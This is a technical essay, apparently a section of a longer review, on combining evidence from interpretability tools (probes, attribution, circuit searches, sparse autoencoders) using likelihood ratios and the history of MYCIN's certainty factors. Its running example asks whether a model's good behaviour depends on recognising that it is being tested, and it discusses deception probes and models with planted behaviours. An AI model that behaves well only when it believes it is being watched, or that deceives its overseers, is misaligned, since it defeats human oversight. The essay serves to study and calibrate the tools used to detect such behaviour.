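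Changing the search settings had a larger effect. In one task, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to name a year later than a given one. One version of the search found a circuit with 28 connections. Another, which replaced activations and averaged scores differently, found one with 10, and the two circuits shared only three connections. Both gave the same answer as the full model on about 80% of prompts, so an investigator could not use performance to choose between them. On the Mary and John task, two versions shared only one connection out of 14, but both circuits disagreed with the model on 69% of prompts. Instability between bad circuits is less worrying, because an investigator should have rejected both anyway.

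A stable circuit can also be uninformative. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, across six tasks and five models. They defined a task's circuit as the parts that appeared in at least half of that task's prompt circuits. They then measured how much of each prompt's circuit the task's circuit covered, and tested whether removing the task's circuit hurt performance on that task more than removing another task's circuit did.

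| What the circuit is made of | Share of each prompt's circuit that the task's circuit covers | Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

The circuits of heads and MLP blocks (the parts of a transformer layer that process each token separately) were consistent mainly because they contained much the same components for every task. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks, which may do general work that every task needs. Neuron circuits were specific to their task, but hardly any neurons recurred from one prompt to the next.

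If removing the circuit for addition changes the model's answer as often as removing the circuit for test awareness does, the changed answer is little evidence for H. The false-alarm rate is high because the answer was likely to change whether or not H was true, so the ratio is close to 1. Removing circuits for unrelated tasks is a much better control than removing random components, which often don't matter for any task.

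Li and Subramani also compared two attribution methods. The two methods' circuits of heads and blocks for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while one method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The choice of method could therefore affect a circuit's contents more than the choice of task.

Even the overlap figures depend on how overlap is calculated. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained models to predict the next step of short logical proofs, then compared an ordinary model with one in which training had forced 75% of the weights to zero. Many attention heads had tied scores, and the software broke ties in numerical order, which favoured the same heads in both models. The top ten heads in the two models' circuits then had an overlap of 0.666. With random tie-breaking, the overlap fell to 0.028, so the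 higher figure was not good evidence of a shared mechanism. When they compared groups of connections instead, the overlap was 0.163, against 0.155 for a random baseline.

Repeating the extraction on the same model gave overlaps of 0.78 to 0.80, only slightly above the sparse model's random baseline of 0.75 to 0.77. Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report the extraction rule, its threshold, how they broke ties, the level at which they compared circuits, and a random baseline. Without these details, another researcher can't tell what counted as a positive result, let alone how often one would occur if H were false.

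### Several explanations that fit equally well

Some of this variation is noise, and using more prompts reduces it. But some arises because several explanations fit all the data, a problem statisticians call **non-identifiability**.

Méloux and colleagues, who found 85 perfect circuits in one tiny network (see the previous section), also varied the network's size. As its hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of valid circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and none of the networks had exactly one.

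Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found something similar in GPT-2. They searched for a circuit for the Mary and John task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both got every prompt right when run alone. They shared 96 connections, an overlap of 4.1%, about what chance would produce.

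Removing either circuit reduced the model to guessing, even though more than 90% of the other circuit was still there, so the two are not simply backups for each other. Some connections seem to matter more than others. A chain of three connections got 86.7% of prompts right, and removing those three from the circuits that the searches had found cut the circuits' average accuracy to 52.3%. Still, when the researchers split the prompts into two groups by the order of the names, the search found accurate circuits for each group that didn't use the chain. The evidence fits a model in which many overlapping routes contribute to the answer, and a search for a small circuit finds one set of routes among many.

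When a circuit search is repeated, few connections may appear every time. Chen and colleagues ran theirs 20 times from different random starting points, without penalizing overlap. The circuits had 987 connections on average, but only 20 connections appeared in all of them.

Repetition can't help with non-identifiability, for a simple reason. If explanations A and B make every possible result of the tool equally likely, then

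P(result | A) / P(result | B) = 1

and twenty results multiply to 1^20, which is still 1. The investigator ends up with exactly the odds they started with. Only a test on which A and B make different predictions can separate them. If both circuits reproduce the model's answers, for example, the investigator could look for an intervention that should change the answer according to A and leave it alone according to B.

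Tools usually make both random and persistent errors, and repetition removes only the random ones. The circuit search in the running example has a hit rate of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. Suppose that in 5% of false cases, a misleading circuit fits so well that the search finds it every time, and that in the other 95%, each run has about a 5.3% chance of a false alarm, which keeps the overall rate at 10%. Suppose also that the search succeeds on every run in 60% of true cases and fails on every run in the rest. Two positive runs then have a combined ratio of 11.4, compared with 6 × 6 = 36 if the runs were treated as independent. No number of runs can push the ratio above 0.6/0.05 = 12, because the search gives a false alarm on every run in the misleading 5% of cases. A different tool might catch these errors, unless it makes the same mistake.

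### When the rates come from another model

Investigators usually can't measure a tool's error rates on the model they care about, because they would need to know already whether H is true of it. They have to measure the rates on small models, or on models trained to have a known mechanism, and hope that the rates are similar on the model they care about.

One method that Mueller and colleagues tested performed very differently across three models. It replaces the activation on each connection in turn and measures the exact effect. On GPT-2 small, it produced the best circuits of any method for the Mary and John task, with an average distance from perfect faithfulness of 0.02, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. On Qwen-2.5 0.5B, the distance on the same task was 0.49. On the model with the known circuit, the method's AUROC was 0.28, worse than random scores. Mueller and colleagues suggest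 that this may be because they ran the method, which is slow, on fewer examples, which would be fixable. But an investigator who had calibrated the method on GPT-2 alone would have trusted it far too much on the other two models.

Circuits may not carry over between prompts either, even within one model. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks by changing the wording, the difficulty or the subject matter, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Both circuits transferred in only 43 of 136 pairs. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task and 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. In AuditBench, a set of models with deliberately planted behaviours, how well tools work also depends on how the behaviour was trained in.

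Suppose the investigator measured the circuit search's false-alarm rate as 0.1 on small models and had no way to check it on the model under study, where it is really 0.3. The hit rate is still 0.6, so the ratio falls from 6 to 2, and the combined ratio for the three tools falls from 72 to 3 × 4 × 2 = 24. If the tools' errors are independent, the posterior odds are 0.25 × 24 = 6, and the probability of H is 85.7% instead of 94.7%. Correcting the false-alarm rate nearly triples the chance that H is false, from 5.3% to 14.3%.

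If the investigator can't tell which rate applies and considers 0.1 and 0.3 equally likely, they should average the rates before calculating the ratio. The average is 0.2, which gives a ratio of 3 and a posterior of 90%. Averaging the two ratios instead would give 4, which overstates the evidence. It also helps to report the posterior under each rate, so that a reader who distrusts the small-model figure can see how much the result depends on it.

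## Certainty factors and why they failed

An investigator who has no reliable error rates could ask an experienced colleague how much each positive result should count, on a scale from -1 to 1, and combine the answers with a formula. Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan developed such a scheme at Stanford in the 1970s for MYCIN, a program that diagnosed blood infections and meningitis and recommended antibiotics. They called the numbers **certainty factors** (CFs), and their scheme became the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based programs. In the 1980s, David Heckerman, Eric Horvitz and others showed that the scheme amounts to Bayes' theorem plus an independence assumption that seldom holds.

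### Why MYCIN needed its own numbers

By the early 1980s, MYCIN's knowledge consisted of about 500 rules. For example, a rule might be that a bacterium that takes up a certain stain and grows in clumps may be *Staphylococcus*. Buchanan and Shortliffe recall in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* (1984) that the doctors who supplied the rules hedged them with words such as "suggests" and "lends credence to", so each rule needed a number for its strength.

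The team first considered using probabilities. Many medical programs of the time applied Bayes' theorem by assuming that each patient had exactly one disease from a list, and that the findings were independent given the disease. Heckerman, in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, an encyclopedia article, calls this the "idiot-Bayes model". These assumptions made the programs practical to build but were often inaccurate. Bayes' theorem also needs priors and conditional probabilities, and there was little data to estimate them from. Getting estimates from doctors was difficult too. Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, remarks that most physicians were not used to thinking in probability ratios, and were more willing to decide whether a finding counts for or against a disease and then rate its strength.

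A CF requires only that rating, not a prior. Shortliffe and Buchanan argued that priors could be left out because MYCIN chose among many possible organisms, so each prior was small. They later acknowledged that MYCIN used the same scheme for yes-or-no questions, where one of the two answers must have a prior of at least 0.5. H in the running example is also a yes-or-no question.

### The two formulas

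A positive CF means that the evidence raises belief in the hypothesis, and a negative CF means that it lowers it. If two rules bear on the same hypothesis, the parallel rule combines them:

- Both positive: CF = CF1 + CF2 − CF1 × CF2
- Both negative: CF = CF1 + CF2 + CF1 × CF2
- Opposite signs: CF = (CF1 + CF2) / (1 − the smaller of |CF1| and |CF2|)

If the conclusion of one rule is the evidence for another, the serial rule multiplies the two CFs, treating a negative CF for the intermediate conclusion as 0.

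Heckerman illustrates the parallel and serial rules with a story in which Mr. Holmes's neighbours telephone to say that his burglar alarm is ringing. A call from Dr. Watson, a practical joker, gets a CF of 0.5 for "the alarm rang", and a call from the more reliable Mrs. Gibbons gets 0.9. If both call, the parallel rule gives 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.95. The rule "if the alarm rang, there was a burglary" has a CF of 0.99, so the serial rule gives 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.94 for a burglary.

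MYCIN originally kept separate totals for and against each hypothesis and subtracted one from the other. Eight or nine supporting rules could bring the total in favour to 0.999, but a single opposing rule with a strength of 0.8 would cut the result to 0.199. MYCIN treated anything up to 0.2 as unknown, so one such rule could cancel any amount of support. Around 1977 the team adopted Bill van Melle's formula for opposite signs, which divides the difference by 1 minus the smaller total. In this example that gives 0.199 / 0.2, or 0.995.

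### A likelihood ratio in disguise

Shortliffe and Buchanan had also defined the CF in terms of probability. For evidence that raises the probability of H, their definition was

CF = (P(H | E) − P(H)) / (1 − P(H))

This is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. For evidence that lowers the probability, they divided by P(H) instead. But this definition does not fit their combining rule. In the running example, the prior is 0.2, and the three tools, each used alone, would raise the probability of H to 43%, 50% and 60%. The CFs are therefore 0.286, 0.375 and 0.5, which the parallel rule combines to 0.777. That corresponds to a probability of 82%, whereas Bayes' theorem gives 94.7%.

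Heckerman (1985), in *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, found another fault in the definition: the order of the evidence affects the answer. For example, a hypothesis might start with a probability of 0.4, with one piece of evidence that has a CF of 0.7 and another that has a CF of -0.5. If the favourable evidence is applied first, the probability rises to 0.82 and then falls to 0.41. If it is applied last, the probability falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76.

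Heckerman therefore set the definition aside and started from the properties that its creators wanted a CF to have. The order of the evidence should not matter, for example, and a CF of 0 should leave belief unchanged. Any measure with these properties turns out to be an increasing function of the likelihood ratio, L. One such function reproduces MYCIN's parallel rule exactly:

CF = (L − 1) / L if L is at least 1

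CF = L − 1 if L is less than 1

For two favourable results, the first line can be written as 1 − CF = 1/L, and the parallel rule as 1 − CF = (1 − CF1) × (1 − CF2). Together these give 1/L = 1/L1 × 1/L2, so the parallel rule is equivalent to multiplying the likelihood ratios.

| Positive result from | Likelihood ratio | CF | Combined CF so far | Combined ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 3 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 3 |
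| Attribution | 4 | 0.75 | 0.917 | 12 |
| Circuit analysis | 6 | 0.833 | 0.986 | 72 |

The 0.986 is 1 − 1/72, which is the product from the first section in another notation. The same equivalence holds for negative results. A failed circuit search has a ratio of 0.44, so its CF is −0.56. Combining that with 0.917 gives 0.8125, which corresponds to a ratio of 5.33. With the prior of 0.2, that ratio gives the same 57% as before.

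### Reading a change as a probability

The CF of 0.986 means that the odds of H should rise by a factor of 72. It is not a 98.6% chance that H is true, because the same increase leads to 94.7% from a prior of 0.2 but only 42% from a prior of 0.01. CFs also cannot show which of several hypotheses is the most probable. In Adams's example, evidence raises one hypothesis from 0.8 to 0.9 and another from 0.2 to 0.8. By the original definition their CFs are 0.5 and 0.75, so the less probable hypothesis has the higher CF. With Heckerman's formula they are 0.56 and 0.94, and the ranking is still wrong. This would happen with any measure of change, because a hypothesis that starts with a low probability has further to rise.

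MYCIN's developers collected absolute degrees of belief from experts, but the program combined them as if they were changes in belief, Horvitz and Heckerman report in their mid-1980s paper *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence*. Shortliffe and Buchanan had encouraged this confusion by noting that a CF is close to P(H | E) when the prior is small. INTERNIST-1, another medical program, had the same flaw. Its experts rated how strongly a finding should make a doctor consider a disease, and the program added the ratings up.

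An investigator can easily repeat this mistake. Suppose five tools give results with a likelihood ratio of 1, which makes them worthless as evidence. The investigator's probability for H stays at 0.2, so when a colleague asks after each result, "How confident are you in H, given this result?", the investigator answers "20%" every time. If the colleague enters each answer as a CF of 0.2, the five combine to 0.67, the same as the probe's genuine evidence.

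Heckerman proposed asking the expert to imagine that the hypothesis has a 50% probability before the evidence, and then to say how probable it is afterwards. An answer of 75% means odds of 3 to 1. Since the starting odds were even, the likelihood ratio is also 3, which gives a CF of 0.667. An expert can also estimate separately how often the evidence appears when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. This suits interpretability better, because those frequencies are a tool's hit rate and false-alarm rate. Doctors also find it more natural to judge how often a disease causes a symptom than how strongly a symptom suggests a disease, since the second judgement also depends on how common the disease and the alternative diagnoses are. MYCIN's rules ran from symptom to disease, so its experts had to make the harder judgement.

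The CFs also mixed the strength of the evidence with the harm of missing a diagnosis. One of MYCIN's rules favoured *Pseudomonas* as the cause of infection in patients with burns, although several other organisms can infect burns. *Pseudomonas* is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics, so the developers gave it extra weight to make sure the treatment covered it. The precaution is sensible, but a reader can't tell how much each consideration contributed to the number. A safety team would create the same problem if it raised the weight of a deception probe because missing a deception would be harmful. It should report the likelihood ratio as measured and lower the probability at which it takes action.

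### Detachment and locality

Rules attracted programmers because they seemed modular, meaning that a programmer could add or delete one without changing the others. Heckerman and Horvitz (1986) point out in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty* that after a programmer deletes a rule, the program will still run, but the numbers on the remaining rules may no longer be right.

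Logical rules don't have this problem. If two lines are parallel, they never meet, and we can rely on that conclusion whatever our reason for thinking that the lines are parallel and whatever else we know. Heckerman, following Judea Pearl, divides modularity into these two principles:

- Detachment: a rule applies no matter how we established its premise.
- Locality: a rule applies no matter what else we know.

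CFs require both principles to hold for uncertain rules. Heckerman continues the story to show that the principles can fail. Mr. Holmes remembers that an earthquake can set off his alarm, then hears a radio report of one. The report makes it more likely that the alarm really rang, but it makes a burglary less likely, because the earthquake accounts for the ringing. Statisticians call this **explaining away**.

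Heckerman supplies probabilities for the whole story, so we can calculate the size of the effect:

| What Holmes has heard | Probability that the alarm rang | Probability of a burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 0.01% |
| Both neighbours' calls | 17% | 0.16% |
| Both calls and the newscast | 73% | 0.06% |

The newscast cuts the probability of a burglary by almost two-thirds. In the CF version, it raises belief in the alarm, and the rule "if the alarm rang, there was a burglary" passes the increase on, so the CF for a burglary goes up from 0.94 to 0.99. This is a failure of detachment, because whether Holmes should believe more strongly in a burglary depends on whether the increase came from a neighbour who heard the alarm or from something that could have caused it.

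Adding a rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary, with a CF of, say, -0.7, does not fully fix the problem. The rule is valid only when Holmes has some reason to think that the alarm rang, so locality fails. If neither neighbour had called, he would learn nothing about burglars from news of an earthquake, but the rule would still lower his belief in a burglary. The only complete fix within the rule format is a separate rule for every combination of calls and newscasts, and the number of combinations doubles with each new item.

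The same thing happens with interventions. Suppose an investigator plans to remove a component that may carry the representation "this is a test", and has a rule that a changed answer supports H. The answer would also change if the component performs a general function that every task needs, like many of the blocks in Li and Subramani's circuits. Suppose 30% of candidate components perform such a function, whether or not H is true. With invented rates, a changed answer has the following value as evidence for H.

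| What the investigator knows about the component | Answer changes if H is true | Answer changes if H is false | Likelihood ratio | CF | Probability of H after a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 0.775 | 0.34 | 2.3 | 0.56 | 36% |
| Removing it also ruins unrelated tasks | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.06 | 0.05 | 21% |
| Removing it leaves unrelated tasks intact | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 | 0.86 | 64% |

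No single CF is right for the rule "if the answer changes, H", because the strength of the evidence depends on the result of another experiment. Detachment also fails, because a change can be more likely for reasons that don't support H. If the investigator learns that the removal ruins arithmetic before trying it on the prompt in question, the probability that the answer will change rises from 43% to 91%, but the probability of H stays at 20%. Adding a rule that damage to unrelated tasks counts against H wouldn't fix this, because that rule is correct only after the answer has changed.

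### Several reports from one source

In Heckerman's other example, someone gets reports from the radio, television and a newspaper that thousands of people have died in the Chernobyl disaster. The three reports are strong evidence if each outlet made its own inquiries, but worth little more than one report if all of them relied on the same telephone interview. The CF model treats both cases the same, so if each report has a CF of 0.6, the parallel rule gives 0.94 in either case. This too is a failure of detachment, since the right way to combine the reports depends on where they came from. The CF model can also err in the other direction, giving the evidence too little weight when the sources are negatively correlated.

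Two interpretability tools can share a source in the same way. Suppose a developer has trained a probe to detect deception, and the probe has partly learned to respond to words such as "scam" and "alibi" because they were common in the deceptive training examples. A user asks for help with a crime novel in a prompt that contains both words, and the probe fires. The investigator then runs an attribution method, which correctly highlights "scam" and "alibi" because those words shaped the reply. The same words produced both results, so the results are not independent signs of deception.

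The combination can be badly wrong even when each tool's error rates are exactly right. Suppose the two tools have the same error rates for deception as they have for H in the running example. Suppose also that 15% of the honest cases contain such words, that the words always set off both tools, and that the tools otherwise err independently. Both tools then give false alarms in 15.9% of honest cases, compared with the 6% we get by multiplying 0.3 by 0.2. If the tools are independent in the deceptive cases, both are positive in 72% of those, so the combined ratio is 4.5 instead of 12. From a prior of 0.2, the two positive results raise the probability of deception to 53%, whereas the parallel rule would give 75%.

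The wording of a rule can affect how much the evidence counts. MYCIN did not allow rules of the form "if A or B or C, then D", so its developers wrote three rules instead. With "or", the CF model takes the largest of the three CFs, but with separate rules it accumulates all of them. Suppose an investigator has probes at three neighbouring layers, which read almost the same activations, and all three are positive. Written as one rule ("if any of these probes fires"), they contribute a CF of 0.667. Written as three rules, they contribute 0.963, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 27 instead of 3.

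Large numbers of weak results are especially dangerous. Buchanan and Shortliffe observe that combined CFs approach 1 quickly, however small the individual CFs are, though they say this never became a serious problem in infectious disease. Interpretability researchers can easily generate weak results, for example by going through the features of a sparse autoencoder and noting each one that seems related to testing. Forty results with a CF of only 0.1 each combine to 0.985, about the same as the three tools in the running example. But features that fire on the same few words are very unlikely to be forty independent pieces of evidence.

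### What the parallel rule assumes

Heckerman and Horvitz state that a piece of evidence can have one fixed CF, whatever else is known, only if it is independent of the other evidence both when H is true and when H is false. They refer readers to Heckerman's 1985 paper for the proof and illustrate the point with two urns. One contains two black balls and one white, and the other contains one black and two white. Someone draws balls from one of the urns without looking inside or putting any back. A black ball on the first draw has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of the mostly black urn. If the second ball is also black, the urn must be the mostly black one, because the other had only one black ball. But if the first ball was white, a black ball on the second draw has a ratio of only 2. "Black on the second draw" therefore has a CF of 1 or 0.5, depending on the first draw. Putting each ball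 back before the next draw makes the draws independent, so every black ball has a CF of 0.5.

Independence when H is false is harder to meet, because "H is false" usually covers several situations, such as "encoded but unused" and "not encoded" in the earlier example with three states. Two probes can be independent in each of these states and still be strongly dependent when all we know is that H is false. In that example, a probe gives a false alarm 30% of the time when H is false. If one probe has given a false alarm, the model probably encodes the concept, so a second probe has a 70% chance of giving one too.

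*Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods* (Johnson, 1985) shows how restrictive the assumption becomes when there are three or more hypotheses, exactly one of which is true. If the pieces of evidence are independent given each hypothesis and also given its negation, then for each hypothesis, at most one piece of evidence can change its probability. Earlier researchers had claimed that no evidence could change any probability under these conditions. Clark Glymour refuted that claim with a counterexample, and Johnson proved the weaker result above.

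The proof is short. Take two pieces of evidence, E1 and E2, and n hypotheses. For any one hypothesis Hi, the two independence conditions together imply

P(E1) P(E2) − P(E1) P(E2 and Hi) − P(E1 and Hi) P(E2) = P(E1 and E2) (1 − P(Hi)) − P(E1 and E2 and Hi)

Adding up this equation over all n hypotheses gives

(n − 2) P(E1) P(E2) = (n − 2) P(E1 and E2)

With two hypotheses, both sides are zero and there is no restriction. With three or more, we can divide by n − 2, and it follows that E1 and E2 must be independent even when nobody knows which hypothesis is true. Putting that back into the first equation leaves

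[P(E1) − P(E1 | Hi)] × [P(E2) − P(E2 | Hi)] = 0

One of the brackets must be zero, so at least one of the two pieces of evidence is as probable under Hi as it is overall, and does not change the probability of Hi.

Johnson illustrates why the assumption is unreasonable with a quantity measured by two instruments. Given the true value, the instruments' errors may well be independent. But if we know only that the value is *not* 5, the two readings will still tend to agree, because both are close to whatever the value is.

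Of the model's three states, "encoded and used" and "encoded but unused" each have a prior of 0.2, and a positive probe has a likelihood ratio of 3 for each. An investigator who keeps a running CF for every explanation would give both a CF of 0.889 after two positive probes, which corresponds to a probability of 69%. The two probabilities add up to 138%, even though only one of the explanations can be true.

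Johnson recommends dropping the assumption about negations but keeping independence given each hypothesis. The investigator multiplies the prior of each state by the probability of all the results in that state, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With two positive probes, this gives "encoded and used" the 49% calculated earlier, instead of 69%. This is the "idiot-Bayes" calculation that certainty factors were supposed to improve on, though it makes weaker assumptions than they do. It would still overcount the crime-novel evidence unless the investigator adds a state for "honest, but the prompt contains words that mislead both tools".

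### Why MYCIN worked anyway

MYCIN still performed well. In an evaluation published in 1979, eight infectious disease specialists judged prescriptions for ten patients without knowing which ones came from the program. MYCIN's prescriptions received an acceptability rating of 65%, while those of five Stanford medical faculty members received between 42.5% and 62.5%.

The exact CF values also seem to have mattered little. In 1979, Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper reran the same ten cases after rounding every rule's CF to a coarser scale. A five-step scale, for instance, had only the positive values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

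| Steps between 0 and 1 | Cases with a different list of organisms | Cases with a different treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 4 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 3 | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 2 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Even when every positive CF had to be 0.5 or 1, seven of the ten patients would have received the same treatment. This suggests that precise CFs are unnecessary, which is true in the running example. Rounding its three CFs to the five-step scale gives 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8, which combine to 0.984, and the probability of H is 94.0% instead of 94.7%.

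But Clancey and Cooper changed the numbers and kept the combining rule, so their experiment could not detect harm from the independence assumption. If the attribution result in the running example only repeats the probe's, the combined ratio falls from 72 to 18 and the probability of H falls to 82%. This change is far larger than the one caused by rounding, and precise CFs would not have prevented the error.

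Flaws in the combining rule also affected MYCIN less because the program seldom had to combine CFs, except for a few key questions. Buchanan and Shortliffe explain that its chains of reasoning were short and that a single rule often settled a conclusion. Adams had suggested much the same in 1976, and warned against expecting comparable success from the model in many other fields. Interpretability is one of those fields, because an investigator with a probe, an attribution score and a circuit must combine them to assess a single claim.

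MYCIN could also get the list of organisms wrong and still recommend the right drug, because one antibiotic works against many organisms. Some decisions about language models similarly don't require knowing whether H is true. A developer who is unsure about H can repeat the safety test with conversations that look more like real use, which is worth doing either way. But someone reporting whether a model's good behaviour depended on recognising a test has to get H right.

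The MYCIN team could also adjust its numbers after seeing how the program did on real patients. Victor Yu, who wrote the meningitis rules, changed the CFs of various rules while looking for a scale that worked with the combining formula and the 0.2 cutoff. In an internal message from 1976, Clancey objected that changing a CF to improve the program's performance violated the idea of a rule as an independent piece of knowledge. He doubted that anyone could give facts a weight "independent of the entire context". Adjustments like Yu's may have hidden some of the formula's errors, but they require cases with trusted answers. For MYCIN, doctors could provide those answers by judging its treatments. An investigator combining interpretability tools would have to adjust the weights on models with planted behaviours.

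Shortliffe later accepted much of the criticism. Heckerman and Shortliffe's *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* describes the theoretical and practical limits of CFs and recommends belief networks instead. These are diagrams of probabilities that can represent several causes of one effect, or a single cause that misleads several tools.

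## How interpretability tools come to share errors

Two tools are likely to go wrong together if researchers built them from the same parts. In the crime-novel example, a probe and an attribution method both reacted to the same words in a prompt. Tools can also share training labels, activations, a set of learned features, an approximation, or the person who reads their output. Any of these can make a second positive result weaker evidence than we would infer from its own likelihood ratio.

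### Why agreement can't measure shared error

Frequent agreement between two tools doesn't show that they share errors, because good tools also agree when both are right. Tools A and B will usually agree if each errs in 5% of cases, independently, whether or not H is true. Tools C and D will also usually agree if each errs in 30% of cases, but mostly in the same ones.

| Pair | How often they agree | Both positive if H is true | Both positive if H is false | Likelihood ratio of two positives |
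|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 90.5% | 90.25% | 0.25% | 361 |
| C and D | 90.5% | 65.25% | 25.25% | 2.6 |

Tools A and B agree with each other as often as tools C and D do. But if the prior probability of H is 20%, positive results from both A and B raise it to 98.9%, while positive results from both C and D raise it to only 39%.

Two tools' results can correlate across all cases even if the tools share no errors, because both are more likely to be positive when hypothesis H is true. To measure shared error, the investigator has to compare the tools on cases where H is known to be false, and separately on cases where it is known to be true.

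For the false cases, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relationship:

chance that both give a false alarm = p1 × p2 + r × √(p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2))

Here p1 and p2 are the tools' false-alarm rates and r is the correlation between their errors. The probe and attribution have false-alarm rates of 0.3 and 0.2, so if their errors are independent, the chance that both give a false alarm is 6%. If r is 0.28, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found between probes on two different language models, that chance rises to 11%. Assuming that the tools are still independent when H is true, the likelihood ratio of two positives then falls from 12 to about 6.5, and the probability of H falls from 75% to 62%.

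If the tools also share misses, two negative results are weaker evidence against H. With a correlation of 0.28 when H is true as well, both tools miss the same 5.4% of true cases instead of 2%, and two negative results divide the odds of H by 11 instead of 28.

These measurements need many cases because three tools with independent errors would all give a false alarm in only 0.6% of false cases. If an investigator ran the tools on 100 false cases and saw no triple false alarm, they could conclude only that the true rate is below about 3%. That guarantees a combined ratio of at least about 14, which is far short of 72. Random networks like those Méloux and colleagues used can supply extra false cases, but they are an easy test.

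Gorbett and colleagues also detected some shared errors without labels. They gave two readers (probes or the models' own answers) a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both readers label both claims true, they share an error. But probes often labeled the false claim true and the true claim false, and the check misses these errors because the two labels are consistent. On three of the four datasets tested this way, it caught only 5% to 39% of the probes' shared errors. The check would be hard to apply to H because it needs pairs in which exactly one claim is true. Given an exam question and a matched everyday request, a model's answers might depend on a representation of being tested in both cases or in neither.

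### Shared prompts, labels and activations

Researchers can use the same pairs of prompts to train a probe and to search for a circuit. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, most circuit searches rely on activation patching, which copies an activation from one prompt's run into another's. Suppose researchers are studying test awareness, and all the test prompts have numbered answer options while the ordinary prompts don't. The probe could learn to detect numbered options, and patching could find the components that process them. Researchers would then be wrong to interpret either result as test awareness, because both would reflect the prompts' layout.

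Gorbett and colleagues measured part of this effect. They normally trained the probes for two models on the same labelled claims, and the errors of logistic probes had a correlation of 0.42 for models from the same family and 0.35 for models from different families. When they trained each probe on a separate half of the claims, the correlation fell by only 0.043, so sharing the exact examples explains a small part of it. Probes built from average differences showed no clear change. But both halves came from the same datasets, so a flaw present throughout a dataset could still affect both probes.

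Tools that read the same layer will all miss a concept that the model represents only in other layers. They also all receive any unusual activations in that layer, such as the few in many transformers that are far larger than the rest. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested a correction that routes the activations' main direction of variation around the autoencoder. For the most important features, the correction improved the scores of automatically written descriptions in GPT-2, three Pythia models and Qwen-2.5-7B, but lowered them in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The average accuracy of probes built on the features changed by less than one percentage point in every model. Tools with the same input therefore don't necessarily share errors, because one may be much more sensitive than another to flaws in that input.

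### Shared feature dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder learns a set of features called its dictionary. A transcoder learns a similar dictionary for the computation inside an MLP block. Researchers can inspect a dictionary's features to see what they respond to, and can also trace circuits through them.

Suppose the dictionary merges "this is a test" and "this is a formal question" into one feature. A researcher sees many test prompts among the examples that activate the feature most, and labels it "test awareness". Circuit tracing then correctly shows that the feature contributes to the answer. The model may be responding only to formality, even though these look like two results in favour of H.

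*DECODE* (2026) describes automatic feature labelling as a chain of dependent steps whose scores are sensitive to the quality of the dictionary. Some of the failures it lists, such as a feature that fires on examples with nothing in common, arise in the dictionary itself, so a better labelling model can't fix them. The dictionary's training data can also cause errors. If profession and gender are strongly correlated in the data, for example, the dictionary could fail to separate them (*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, 2026).

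Repeating the analysis with a second dictionary is a useful check. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) cites work in which autoencoders trained from different random seeds found different features, so a conclusion that holds for both dictionaries is less likely to come from a quirk of one. The same work found that random autoencoders matched trained ones on some measures of probing and editing. The investigator should therefore also try a random dictionary, because a result that it reproduces does not depend on the learned features.

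### Shared gradient approximations

To measure exactly how much a component matters, a researcher replaces its activation a with its activation on another prompt, a + δ, and records the change in some output score M:

exact effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Attribution patching avoids a separate run for every component by estimating this effect as δ multiplied by the gradient of M. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) notes that this estimate has become standard in automated circuit discovery, circuits built from sparse features and large-scale circuit tracing.

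Attribution patching assumes that the model responds linearly to a replacement. Suppose an attention head divides its attention between two tokens and gives one of them 99%. The gradient there is close to zero. If a replacement lowers that token's raw attention score by 5, the gradient predicts that its share will fall by 5 percentage points, but it actually falls by 59, to 40%. *AtP* (2024) shows that this kind of saturation makes attribution patching miss many components that matter. The estimates can also be too large. In one comparison, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a weak correlation between estimated and exact effects (R² = 0.27), with estimates typically about twice the exact effects.

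Zhang and Wang tested 14 combinations of model and task. The average error for the five most important components was between 7% and 69% of the full range of true effects. In GPT-2, one attention head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by its exact effect on the Mary and John task but 27th by its estimated effect. An investigator who checked attribution scores and then ran a circuit search based on the same estimates could miss this head twice and take the second result as confirmation of the first. Exact tests on only the 20 highest-scoring heads would also miss it.

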